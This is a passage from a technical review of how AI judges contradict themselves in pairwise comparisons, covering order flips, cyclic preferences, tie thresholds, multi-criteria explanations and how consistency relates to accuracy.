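On Sage's hard set, Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5-Chat flipped on 29% of mathematics pairs and 29% of safety pairs, but on 57% of pairs that tested precise instruction-following. Gemini 2.5 Pro varied less, flipping on 19% of mathematics pairs, 27% of safety pairs and 29% of instruction-following pairs.

On the hard set, ten of the thirteen models flipped less often on safety questions than they did overall, but on the easy set, ten flipped more often. A developer who wants a judge for safety work therefore cannot infer its reliability from its overall score, or from its safety score on a different kind of answer.

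For twelve of the thirteen models, the hard mathematics questions also needed more changes per question than the hard set as a whole, after subtracting the minimum due to flips. For GPT-4o-mini, the remainder was 1.02 changes per question in mathematics, compared with 0.34 across the hard set. Ties may be part of the reason, since several solutions to one problem can reach the same answer.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 on long answers to "how" and "why" questions. Gemini did worst of the three, although Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in Sage. A judge's rank on one test may not carry over to another, especially when one of the tests mostly measures order flips.

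The evidence on code is thinner. In Yagubyan's experiment, which included three coding tasks, the judge saw the same two answers 50 times in random order. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority. For each judge, the figure was above 20% on eight questions, concentrated in coding, writing and reasoning. These figures are not cycle rates, but they suggest how common cycles could be. If the majority verdicts on three answers formed a ranking and each single verdict went against it 13.6% of the time, about 12% of triples would be cyclic. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers, so judges should be more consistent in a typical evaluation.

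Pokharel and colleagues tested judges on deciding which homeless households or emergency patients should come first, a task with much more at stake than comparing chatbot answers. They ran three small open models, with seven or eight billion parameters, on records of 325 single adults, 698 families, 561 young people and 500 patients. Llama 3 8B produced the lowest share of cycles on all four datasets, and Qwen2.5 7B the highest on three. The third judge, DeepSeek's reasoning-trained version of Llama 8B, was less consistent than the ordinary Llama model, as in the results of Wang and colleagues.

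The share of cyclic triples in these tests stayed roughly constant as the lists grew longer. This would be expected for any judge, because Pokharel and colleagues made the shorter lists by sampling at random from the longer ones, and a random sample has the same cyclic share on average as the full list. They contrast the result with their Bradley–Terry judge, whose cyclic share falls toward zero as the list grows, but the constant share is not evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. It does confirm that a few dozen cases can be enough to estimate a judge's cyclic share.

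### Judges released in 2026

No one appears to have published a cycle rate for the strongest models of 2026. The newest judges with a published count are two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) found no strict cycles in their judgments of school texts and student essays, and most of the violations it did find involved ties. The paper counted a pair as a tie if the model's verdict changed when the two texts were swapped, which happened on 20–27% of pairs for both models. This rule removes many strict cycles.

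Larger open models from 2026 still have intransitive preferences, at least on tasks that judges don't usually do. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models chose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and each model compared all 1,225 pairs repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt.

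The researchers then measured how far the observed win rates fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. In nearly every combination of model and task, the shortfall was larger than random variation around a single ranking would produce. The violations persisted when the researchers looked at one prompt and one order at a time. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

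These results show that newer models can have preferences that no single ranking explains. They don't show what share of triples are cyclic. A judge that is inconsistent about jokes or moral dilemmas may also be more consistent when comparing the quality of two answers.

Researchers have measured other faults in the leading commercial models. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 leaned clearly toward one of the two positions, while GPT-5.4 showed almost no lean. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measures how much Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol favor their own answers in medical evaluation. A cycle rate can't be calculated from either bias, because a biased judge can still be consistent. For instance, a judge that always favors its own answers can still rank everything without contradiction.

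Cost does not explain the gap. Feng and colleagues estimate that a full Sage run costs less than $7 with a cheap commercial model and takes under an hour. The hard set requires about 37 million input tokens (the word fragments that models read), which would cost less than $200 at $5 per million. The text the judge writes before each verdict would cost extra.

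## Why the contradictions arise

A judge can contradict itself because it makes random errors around one consistent ranking, or because its preferences run in a circle. Repeating the comparisons helps to tell these apart. The judge in the earlier Bradley–Terry example has one consistent ranking, yet it produces a cycle nearly one time in five with one verdict per pair. Taking the majority of 51 verdicts on each pair reduces that rate to less than one in a thousand. But a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each in 70% of trials, would produce a cycle 37% of the time with one verdict per pair and more than 99% of the time with majorities of 51.

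Most of the contradictions in published tests of AI judges seem to come from answers that are close in quality, the order in which answers are shown, and the way ties are treated. A few cycles remain even when judges see each pair in both orders. The usual explanation is that a judge weighs several criteria differently from one comparison to the next, but there is little direct evidence of this from judges that grade model outputs.

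### Close pairs

Even a judge with one consistent ranking often makes mistakes on close pairs, where the two outputs are nearly equal in quality, and these mistakes can produce a cycle. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of a cycle among three evenly spaced answers depends only on how often each answer beats the one ranked just below it.

| Win rate against the next answer down | Chance of a cycle |
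|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 22% |
| 70% | 15% |
| 80% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 0.5% |

The results for GPT-4-Turbo follow this pattern. Besides the four sets of models described earlier, Xu and colleagues examined all 1,140 possible triples of their 20 models and found that intransitive verdicts were most common where all three models had similar win rates on the AlpacaEval leaderboard.

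GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of contradictions did not depend on how close the compared models were in quality. Xu and colleagues suggest that it could not tell the answers apart even when they differed clearly in quality. A weak judge can struggle to distinguish the answers of two models that are far apart on a leaderboard.

Random error would make a judge contradict itself mostly on close answers, but this pattern doesn't rule out circular preferences. A judge whose criteria change would show the same pattern, because an answer that is better on every criterion wins however the judge weighs them.

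### The order of the answers

Repetition alone does not expose position bias. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer, and a researcher shows it A before B, B before C, and C before A. The judge will produce the same cycle every time, even though it has no preference among the answers. Swapping the order reverses all three verdicts, so a test for real preferences has to run each comparison in both orders.

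Most order flips appear to be a stable response to the order, not random variation. Feng and colleagues collected 20 verdicts on each of 800 pairs and concluded that a single verdict matches the judge's most common one at least 97% of the time. If each verdict departs from the usual one 3% of the time, chance alone would make the two orders disagree on about 6% of pairs, but the thirteen judges in the Sage test flipped on 25–57% of hard pairs.

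Adding randomness also made little difference. Feng and colleagues ran Qwen3 4B at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, and its flip rate on the hard set stayed between 37.8% and 37.9%. But the 97% figure is an average, and verdicts on the closest pairs probably vary more.

If a researcher randomizes the order of each pair, position bias has the same effect as random error. For example, if a judge cannot tell three answers apart in quality and always picks the one shown first, its choices will form a cycle a quarter of the time, as coin flips would.

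Xu and colleagues divided AlpacaEval's 805 instructions into two groups to find out whether order effects explain all the contradictions. They called an instruction consistent if the judge preferred the same answer in both orders for all three pairs of models, and ambiguous if any preference changed. For GPT-4-Turbo and the three most similar models, 217 instructions were consistent and 588 were ambiguous. The judge's verdicts were intransitive on 67 of the ambiguous instructions (11.4%) and one of the consistent ones (0.5%).

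That one case was a strict cycle, since it remained when the researchers removed their tie band. Xu and colleagues conclude from the cases among consistent instructions that position bias is not the only cause and that the judge's criteria are also intransitive. One instruction out of 217 is weak evidence for that conclusion. They also tried five other prompts on the same three models, and the number of such cases ranged from 0 to 10.

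| What GPT-4-Turbo had to do | Consistent instructions | Intransitive among consistent | Intransitive among ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only a verdict | 217 | 1 | 67 |
| Give only a verdict, using a checklist | 227 | 0 | 64 |
| Reason first | 301 | 1 | 152 |
| Reason first, using a checklist | 268 | 5 | 172 |
| Reason first, with ties allowed | 210 | 5 | 139 |
| Reason first, using a checklist, with ties allowed | 181 | 10 | 183 |

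When two answers are close in quality, a judge is both more sensitive to their order and more prone to random error. Ambiguous instructions would therefore have more cycles even if position bias caused none of them, so the large gap between consistent and ambiguous instructions does not show that order effects cause the remaining violations.

Xu and colleagues provide better evidence of cause by comparing two procedures on the same answers with the same judge, GPT-4-Turbo. They either averaged its preferences over both orders of the answers or assigned the order at random. Averaging produced 17–44% fewer intransitive cases than random order, with the smallest reduction for the three most similar models. Some of this reduction could come from averaging out ordinary random error, so the effect of order may be smaller.

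Reasoning before the verdict raised the number of consistent instructions from 217 to 301, but it also raised the number of intransitive ones from 68 to 153. Intransitivity may have risen because a judge becomes nearly certain of an answer after arguing for it. If it argues for a different answer in each order, the average is near 50%, which the researchers count as a tie. This can't be the whole explanation, because the number of intransitive instructions also rose without the tie band, from 23 to 47.

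### When a tie-based violation is reasonable

A judge can violate transitivity by declaring ties, without making any mistake. In 1956 the psychologist and mathematician Duncan Luce described a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. He imagined a row of 401 cups running from one cube to five, each with one hundredth of a cube more than the last. The person can't taste the difference between neighboring cups and so has no preference between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

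Luce called this kind of preference a semiorder. In its simplest form, each item has a value v, and there is a threshold t below which differences go unnoticed:

A beats B only if v(A) > v(B) + t

If neither answer leads by more than t, they tie. The earlier example of three essays worth 76, 73 and 70 points is a semiorder with a threshold of just under five points.

A semiorder allows ties to be intransitive, but not wins. If A beats B and B beats C, then A leads C by more than twice the threshold and must beat it. Xu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues count 14 patterns as violations. The six with two ties and one win fit a semiorder. The other eight do not. In six of those, A beats B and B beats C, but A and C tie, and the remaining two are strict cycles. A violation rate that combines all 14 therefore includes verdicts that a careful judge with a limited ability to tell responses apart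 should give.

Some of these violations come from the researcher's threshold for a tie. Suppose a judge prefers A to B with probability 52% and B to C with probability 52%. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that it prefers A to C with probability 54%. If it does, its preferences are transitive. But with a tie band from 47.5% to 52.5%, as in Xu and colleagues, A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C, which counts as a violation.

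Letting the judge declare ties has a similar effect. When GPT-4-Turbo reasoned first, this option raised the number of intransitive instructions from 47 to 92, even without the tie band.

However, tie-based violations can come from guessing as well as from careful judgment. The coin-flipping judge described earlier, whose order flips count as ties, produces two ties and one win on 37.5% of triples, which make up nearly two-thirds of its violations. A better test is whether the judge follows the other rules of a semiorder. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, then any fourth answer D must either lose to A or beat C. A judge with a fixed threshold always satisfies this rule, but a guessing judge often breaks it.

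### Several criteria at once

Order effects and unnoticed differences do not explain a strict cycle that stays the same in both orders. Such a cycle can arise if the judge compares answers on several criteria. Suppose it ranks three answers as follows.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Depth | B | C | A |
| Clarity | C | A | B |

A judge that weighs accuracy, clarity and depth equally, and prefers whichever answer is better on more of them, can prefer A to B on accuracy and clarity, B to C on accuracy and depth, and C to A on depth and clarity. This is Condorcet's voting paradox with criteria in place of voters. The judge has made no error, and repeating the comparisons with the answers in either order will give the same cycle.

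Cycles become possible when a judge with several criteria only counts which answer is ahead on each one, or when the weight of a criterion depends on the answers being compared. Adding up points, by contrast, always gives a consistent ranking. If the judge gave three points for first place on each criterion, two for second and one for third, each answer would get six points and all three would tie. If one criterion carries more than half the weight, it decides every pair and no cycle can form.

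The standard prompts allow contradictions because they don't fix how a judge should weigh different qualities. The prompt used by Zheng and colleagues lists factors such as accuracy and depth but does not say how much each one counts, and Feng and colleagues use almost the same wording. A judge might reasonably reward accuracy when one answer contains an error, and depth when both are correct.

### What happens when the criteria are fixed

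Feng and colleagues tested whether judges contradict themselves because they apply different criteria to different answers to the same question, which they call "situational preference". They had the judge write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair of answers. Order flips fell by 16.1%, and the number of verdicts that had to change to produce a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%.

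About 84% of the flips and 89% of the required changes therefore remained. A reduction of this size does not support Feng and colleagues' claim that the result shows "extreme situational preferences".

The result is also weak evidence about cycles in particular. On the hard set, the thirteen judges needed an average of 6.57 changes per question. Order flips alone required at least 6.19 of these, which leaves at most 0.38 for everything else. If the rubric had the reported effects on a judge with these average scores, the total would fall to 5.85 and the minimum due to flips would fall to 5.19, so the remainder would rise to about 0.65.

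This increase may include cycles that flipped pairs had hidden until the flips disappeared, so the rubric did not necessarily cause new ones. Either way, the increase means that the improvement came from fewer order flips. Criteria that change from one pair to the next cannot explain an order flip, since the judge compares the same two answers both times. To explain one, the criteria would have to change with the order of the answers.

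The rubric may also have helped for other reasons, such as giving the judge more guidance or making it reason about the question first. A useful control would have the judge write a new rubric for every pair. If the benefit came from fixed criteria, these rubrics should help less.

Nor does the experiment set an upper limit on the role of criteria. A rubric that lists accuracy, depth and clarity without saying how to combine them still allows the cycle in the table above. (Whether rubrics are a practical remedy is a separate question, which comes later.)

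A related experiment shows that writing an explanation can make a judge's verdicts more or less stable. When Feng and colleagues told judges to give a verdict without explaining it, Qwen3 30B's flip rate on hard pairs rose from 41% to 65%, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 47% to 35%. Feng and colleagues suggest that only stronger models can do without the explanation. But GPT-4o-mini, one of the least consistent judges on the hard set, also had a lower flip rate without it, 42% instead of 50%.

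### Why a constant cycle rate reveals little

If cycles came only from random error around one ranking, counting them might reveal this. Pokharel and colleagues argue from such a count. The share of cyclic triples in their data stayed roughly constant as the lists grew, so they conclude that the models' errors do not depend on how far apart two cases are, whereas under Bradley–Terry they would.

The conclusion does not follow, because the shorter lists were random samples of the longer ones. Random sampling keeps the expected share constant across list lengths for any judge. In the Bradley–Terry simulation, the share falls because new items extend the range of strengths.

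For example, Llama 3 8B had a ζ of 0.929 on the 325 single adults, which means 1.8% of triples were cyclic. A Bradley–Terry judge would produce the same share if households adjacent in the ranking were about 0.046 apart in strength. It would prefer a household to the next one down 51% of the time, and to one 50 places down 91% of the time. If a researcher drew half of these households at random, the expected share would still be 1.8%. If the researcher instead doubled the list by extending it at both ends with the same spacing, the share would fall to about 0.5%.

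The size of the share is no more informative than its constancy, because a single cycle rate can never rule out the Bradley–Terry model. An appendix to the paper shows that for any number of items and any expected ζ between 0 and 1, some spacing in the model produces that value.

The data could support a better test of whether errors depend on the distance between cases. If they do, cycles should be concentrated among households with similar vulnerability scores and patients with similar urgency levels. If they don't, cycles should be almost as common among cases that are far apart.

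### Testing for a single ranking

Chawla and colleagues ran a more direct test by collecting repeated verdicts on the same pairs from seven open-weight models. They asked whether any single ranking with random error could explain the models' choices among jokes, moral dilemmas, cities and isotopes.

They first order the items by their average win rate against all the others, known as the Borda score. For every triple i, j, k in that order, they then calculate how far the win rates fall short of strong stochastic transitivity:

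max(0, max(P(i beats j), P(j beats k)) − P(i beats k))

The test statistic averages this shortfall over all triples. If i beats j 70% of the time and j beats k 60% of the time, but i beats k only 50% of the time, the shortfall is 20 percentage points.

Random variation produces some shortfall even when there is a single ranking, so the researchers estimate how much to expect. They fit a curve that turns the gap between two Borda scores into a win rate. The curve may have any shape as long as it never falls and gives 50% for a gap of zero, so the test does not depend on the Bradley–Terry formula. They then simulate 1,000 sets of verdicts from the curve, with as many trials per pair as in the real data. A real shortfall larger than nearly all the simulated ones counts as evidence against a single ranking.

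The design also addresses some simpler explanations. The two items are labeled with randomly chosen letters, so a preference for the letter A cannot consistently favor one of them. The test is also repeated separately for each of eight combinations of prompt and order, because a model could follow one ranking under one prompt and a different ranking under another, and pooling the verdicts could then create a contradiction that neither prompt produces alone. The excess shortfall remained statistically significant in all eight tests.

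The shortfall varied greatly, however. The median over the eight combinations of the shortfall beyond what chance would produce ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas. The curve is an approximation, since equal gaps in Borda score can correspond to different gaps in strength. That could matter for the smallest results but probably not for the largest.

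A judge can fail the test of strong stochastic transitivity without having cycles. Suppose answer B is a copy of answer A with one added typo, and C is a completely different answer. A judge might prefer A to B 99% of the time, B to C 55% of the time and A to C 56% of the time. The test requires a preference for A over C at least 99% of the time, so the judge falls 43 points short. Yet the ranking A, B, C agrees with every majority preference.

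Such cases are likely in AI feedback, where one model often writes several similar answers. The test rules out a single ranking in which the win rate depends only on the difference in strength. The earlier GPT-OSS 20B example is a stronger result because the model's choices among an athlete, an executive and an old woman formed a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all three preferences.

### Several rankings in one model

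Chawla and colleagues propose that one model can contain several rankings, each consistent on its own. Language models learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and later from the feedback of many annotators. They compare such a model to a parliament whose members take turns answering.

In their mixture model, each verdict begins with a random choice of one ranking, called a component. Component k has probability π_k. With probability α_k the model then flips a fair coin, and otherwise it follows the Bradley–Terry formula with that component's strengths:

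P(i beats j) = Σ π_k × [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(−(s_ik − s_jk)))]

Three equally likely components with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B would again produce a cycle, with each preference winning up to two-thirds of the time. The judge with three criteria considers all of them in every comparison and gives the same circular verdicts each time. A judge that switches among rankings would instead give varying verdicts, and the cycle would appear only in its average preferences.

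The researchers allow up to five components and calculate an effective number, which is 1 if one component has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. For example, human answers to the moral dilemmas split into components with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives an effective number of 2.57. Answers in the largest component tend to protect children and pregnant women, and those in the next tend to protect people of high status, such as doctors and executives.

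The table gives the effective number of components for each model and task, followed by the median excess shortfall in percentage points. An asterisk marks a fit the researchers consider unreliable.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Isotopes | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 / 7.8 | 4.08 / 2.1 | 1.64* / 2.4 | 2.99 / 1.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 / 2.6 | 1.99 / 1.9 | 2.00 / 1.2 | 2.18 / 1.7 |
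| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 / 8.6 | 1.00 / 4.1 | 1.00 / 2.8 | 1.00 / 2.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 / 3.3 | 1.00 / 3.1 | 3.12 / 1.1 | 1.00 / 1.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 / 9.2 | 1.00 / 7.7 | 3.49* / 5.8 | 4.86 / 6.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* / 3.9 | 4.48 / 5.5 | 1.88 / 3.8 | 3.03 / 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 / 8.6 | 2.97* / not listed | 1.00 / 1.7 | 1.11 / 0.02 |

The mixture model has just one component in eight of the 28 combinations. A single component always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, even with the coin flips, so it cannot explain any excess shortfall. Yet all eight combinations have an excess shortfall, of 1.1 to 7.7 points. OLMo 3 7B has a single component on isotopes and a shortfall of 7.7 points, while GPT-OSS 20B has nearly four components on moral dilemmas and a shortfall of 2.6. Something other than a mixture of rankings must cause at least some of these contradictions.

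The highest counts are also doubtful. Two combinations come close to the limit of five, which means the fit divides the weight almost equally among all five components. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four components well but was less accurate with five.

As an independent check, Chawla and colleagues left out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture usually predicted them at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking did. The improvement was largest for moral dilemmas and isotopes, and small or absent for jokes and cities, although several models had more than one component on those last two tasks as well.

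Multiple components can reflect confusion about a fact rather than different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, 41st in its main component but third in two others with a combined weight of 41%. The model seems to be confused about this one city. An AI judge could contradict itself in the same way if it were unsure whether a claim in one of the answers was true.

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to AI judges, because the models were choosing among items, not grading the outputs of other models. Rating jokes comes closest to a judge's work, and the excess shortfall there was between 1.1 and 5.8 points. The components are also a statistical description, and Chawla and colleagues do not claim to have found separate rankings inside the models. They note that their method cannot distinguish a mixture from errors correlated across comparisons.

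### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have argued over the same question for decades. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky offered people choices among five gambles. The prize fell in steps from $5.00 to $4.00 while the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. Because he showed the chances as sectors of a circle, neighboring gambles looked almost equally likely to win, and many participants took the larger prize. When they compared the first and last gambles, the difference in chances was obvious and they preferred the safer one, which completed a cycle.

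In Tversky's explanation, a person ignores small differences on one criterion and decides by another, but decides by the first criterion when the difference is large. An AI judge could do the same with accuracy and style. Suppose three answers score 80, 77 and 74 for accuracy and 60, 70 and 80 for style, and the judge ignores accuracy gaps of less than five points. It will prefer the second answer to the first and the third to the second because of style, but the first to the third because of accuracy.

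His experiment does not show how common such cycles are. He selected eight of 18 volunteers for the main study because a preliminary session suggested they might be intransitive. Most of the eight showed the pattern when he repeated each choice 20 times.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober challenged the interpretation in 2011. They argued that a person may have a consistent ranking at every moment but change it over time, so that only the averages form a cycle. This is the same idea as the mixture of rankings in language models, and it has a testable consequence:

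P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) + P(C beats A) ≤ 2

Any ranking of three items can satisfy at most two of these preferences, so no mixture of rankings can bring the sum above 2. Regenwetter and his colleagues ran a new version of Tversky's experiment and found that nearly all participants' choices were compatible with such limits. They attribute the apparent cycles mostly to people changing their minds.

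The test assumes that repeated choices are independent, which is doubtful for people who remember their earlier answers. Separate calls to a language model share no memory, so the test suits AI judges better. The judge that makes each of the choices A over B, B over C and C over A in 70% of trials has a sum of 2.1, which is slightly too high for any mixture of consistent rankings. A judge that always counts the same three criteria, as in the earlier table, has a sum of 3.

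## What a contradiction shows about a judge's accuracy

If a set of answers has a right order, a judge whose verdicts form a cycle has made at least one mistake. A judge with no cycles may still be wrong about every pair. Contradictions therefore set a minimum for a judge's error rate, but no maximum. Judges that contradict themselves less tend to be more accurate, although most of the evidence for this comes from order flips rather than cycles.

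### The minimum number of errors

Because no ranking can agree with all three verdicts in a cycle, at least one of them must be wrong. Feng and colleagues extend this argument to larger sets by finding the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for the rest to fit some ranking. The judge made at least that many errors, because correcting all its errors would make the verdicts fit the right ranking. On the hard set of their Sage test, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed an average of 4.08 changes in 30 verdicts. If the answers to each question have a right order, at least 13.6% of its verdicts were wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, the minimum is 29.6%.

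The share of cyclic triples also gives a lower bound. Each cyclic triple contains at least one wrong verdict, and each verdict belongs to n − 2 triples, so T cyclic triples require at least T/(n − 2) errors. Dividing by the number of pairs gives

error rate ≥ r / 3

where r is the share of cyclic triples. When Mistral Small 3.1 judged the coherence of summaries, 4.1% of triples were cyclic, so at least 1.4% of its verdicts were wrong.

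The true error rate can be far above either bound. A judge that ranks five answers in the reverse of the correct order gets all ten pairs wrong, but none of its verdicts has to change to produce a consistent ranking.

### Whether there is a right order

For some tasks it is reasonable to assume a right order, as in mathematics, where a correct solution should beat an incorrect one. But two correct solutions may be equally good. If a judge must pick a winner from each pair of three equally good answers, its choices can form a cycle without any of them being wrong. Such ties can be common. In a set of student essays that Brocai and Becker used, the two essays had the same human score in 28% of pairs.

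For open-ended tasks, the right order depends on the standard. Pokharel and colleagues describe two conflicting standards in homeless services. Policies often prioritize the most vulnerable households, but caseworkers are evaluated on outcomes that favor helping the households that would benefit most. A judge that applied one standard to some pairs and the other to the rest could produce a cycle in which every verdict is defensible.

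The argument still works if the developer wants a strict ranking. A cycle contradicts every strict ranking, so at least one verdict disagrees with whichever ranking the developer adopts. The argument fails if the reference is itself a set of pairwise majority votes. Condorcet showed that such votes can form a cycle, and a judge that matched them perfectly would produce the same cycle.

Inconsistent human verdicts don't show whether the answers have a right order. In the Sage test, the annotators' verdicts needed 6.52 changes per hard question to become consistent, so if the answers had a right order, at least 22% of the verdicts were wrong. Feng and colleagues conclude that human labels are an unreliable gold standard. But several people judged each question, so the inconsistency may instead reflect their different standards.

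### From a cycle rate to an error rate

With an assumption about how errors are distributed, a cycle rate gives an estimate of the error rate as well as a minimum. Suppose a judge gets each pair wrong with the same probability e, independently of the others. As shown earlier, the expected share of cyclic triples is then

r = e(1 − e)

Solving for the smaller value of e gives

e = (1 − √(1 − 4r)) / 2

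A cyclic share of 4.1% implies that 4.3% of verdicts are wrong, and a share of 25% implies that the judge is choosing at random. GPT-4-Turbo's highest violation rate in the study by Xu and colleagues, 8.45%, would imply an error rate of 9.3%. But most of those violations depended on the tie band, and without it the violation rate was 2.9%, which implies an error rate of about 3%.

The formula gives the same cyclic share for e and 1 − e, so a share of 4.1% fits a judge that is wrong 95.7% of the time as well as one that is wrong 4.3% of the time. The estimated error rate also becomes imprecise as the share approaches 25%, since error rates of 30% and 40% give shares of 21% and 24%.

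The larger problem is that judges make most of their mistakes on close pairs. Pokharel and colleagues use a more general formula in which the chance of a mistake, q, can differ from pair to pair. If the right order is A, B, C, then

P(cycle) = (1 − q_AB)(1 − q_BC) q_AC + q_AB q_BC (1 − q_AC)

If all three chances equal e, this reduces to e(1 − e). But if the judge always ranks A and C correctly and has an error rate of e on each of the two closer pairs, the chance of a cycle is e². An error rate of 20% therefore makes 16% of triples cyclic in the first case and 4% in the second.

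The table compares five judges of eight answers, which form 28 pairs and 56 triples.

| The judge's mistakes | Wrong verdicts | Cyclic triples | Error rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely on every pair | 12.5% | 10.9% | 12.5% |
| Flips a coin between neighbors in the ranking, otherwise right | 12.5% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| Only the best answer against the worst | 3.6% | 10.7% | 12.2% |
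| Always prefers the longer answer, when length is unrelated to quality | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Reverses the right order | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first and third judges have almost the same cycle rate, although the first makes three and a half times as many mistakes, so the formula is useful only if a developer already knows roughly where the judge's errors fall.

### Judges that are consistent and wrong

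A judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle, because answers can be ranked by length. The same is true of any fixed rule that scores each answer and prefers the higher score. Repeating the comparisons or swapping the order of the answers wouldn't expose the judge's mistakes either.

Current judges don't seem to follow length this closely. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including several from early 2026, on the human preferences in MT-Bench. For every judge, the correlation between its verdicts and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011.

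Other surface features could still mislead a judge without making it inconsistent. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model could reproduce human and benchmark labels from the surface form of two answers alone. The model matched 55–67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge can therefore agree with people about two-thirds of the time while ignoring what the answers mean.

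Chen and colleagues also scored judges on invariance, which is how well a verdict holds when only surface features change, and sensitivity, which is how well it responds when the quality being judged changes. Judges selected for high invariance averaged 0.945 on invariance but only 0.319 on sensitivity.

A judge can also repeat its verdicts reliably and still be inaccurate. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of at least 0.95, so it almost always gave the same verdict when asked again. It also had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges and the lowest accuracy, 64.5%, on JudgeBench, which labels answers by objective correctness. Showing the answers in both orders would expose that bias, but low position bias doesn't guarantee accuracy either. GPT-5.4 mini had much less position bias than DeepSeek V3.2, but it matched 69.6% of the JudgeBench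 labels, while DeepSeek matched 79.1%.

Two studies of pointwise scores suggest that a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B repeated its scores exactly 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 92.3% of the time, yet Llama's scores agreed less with human ratings. The difference in agreement was largest in mathematics, where the correlation with human ratings was 0.03 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen.

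*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that judges scoring essays were precise, but each was too harsh or too lenient in its own way. The temperature setting caused between 38% and 100% of the variation among a judge's repeated scores. Lowering the temperature can therefore make a judge look more reliable, but it barely changed how harsh the scores were.

### What inconsistency says about a single answer

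A contradiction can still be a useful sign that the judge may be wrong about that item. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from financial exams and financial reports, along with variants that were reworded, translated or otherwise altered. They scored the consistency of each set of answers from 0 to 1. The model's answer was wrong 34% of the time when consistency was below 0.8, and 6% of the time when it was higher.

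But the models were highly consistent on about 90% of items, so 60% of all their wrong answers were among the consistent ones, and a developer who checked only the inconsistent answers would have missed them. For 78% of these errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

The models in this experiment were answering questions rather than judging answers, so the percentages may not hold for judges. But the same arithmetic applies. If a judge is consistent on most pairs, even a low error rate on those pairs can account for most of its mistakes.

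Yagubyan found that instability in pairwise judging was similarly concentrated in certain questions. On average, 13–14% of repeated verdicts went against the majority, but for the median question the rate was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 8 of the 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on 10. Repeated trials can identify the questions on which a judge is inconsistent, but they can't show whether its verdicts on the others are correct.

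### Whether more consistent judges are more accurate

The strongest evidence that consistency predicts accuracy comes from the Sage test. Feng and colleagues compared its two measures with the error rates of the same thirteen judges on labeled data. The labels came from the adversarial part of LLMBar, which pairs a correct response with a worse one written to look appealing, and from RewardBench 2, which covered 599 of Sage's 650 questions. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 would mean that the judges fall in the same order on the Sage measure as on error rate.

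| Sage measure | Errors on LLMBar | Errors on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs with an order flip | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Verdicts to change for a consistent ranking | 0.79 | 0.88 |

These correlations are high, but they are weak evidence about cycles because order flips account for almost all of the second measure. The flip rate alone predicts errors slightly better. The results provide no evidence that counting transitivity failures adds information once a developer knows how often a judge flips.

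General ability could explain both results. The 13 judges range from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a more capable model may flip less and make fewer mistakes without either causing the other. Consistency could still help a developer choose among such judges, but making a judge more consistent might not make it more accurate. The sample is also small, and with 13 judges a correlation of 0.79 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9.

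*Who can we trust?* had eight small open models compare summaries and chatbot replies, then estimated a reliability score for each model from those comparisons alone. Models with higher scores had fewer cycles (correlations of 0.90 on summaries and 0.93 on replies) and agreed more with human rankings (0.72 and 0.67).

Two quantities that both correlate this strongly with a third must also correlate with each other. Here, the correlation between having few cycles and agreeing with humans must be at least 0.35 on both datasets and could be as high as 0.9.

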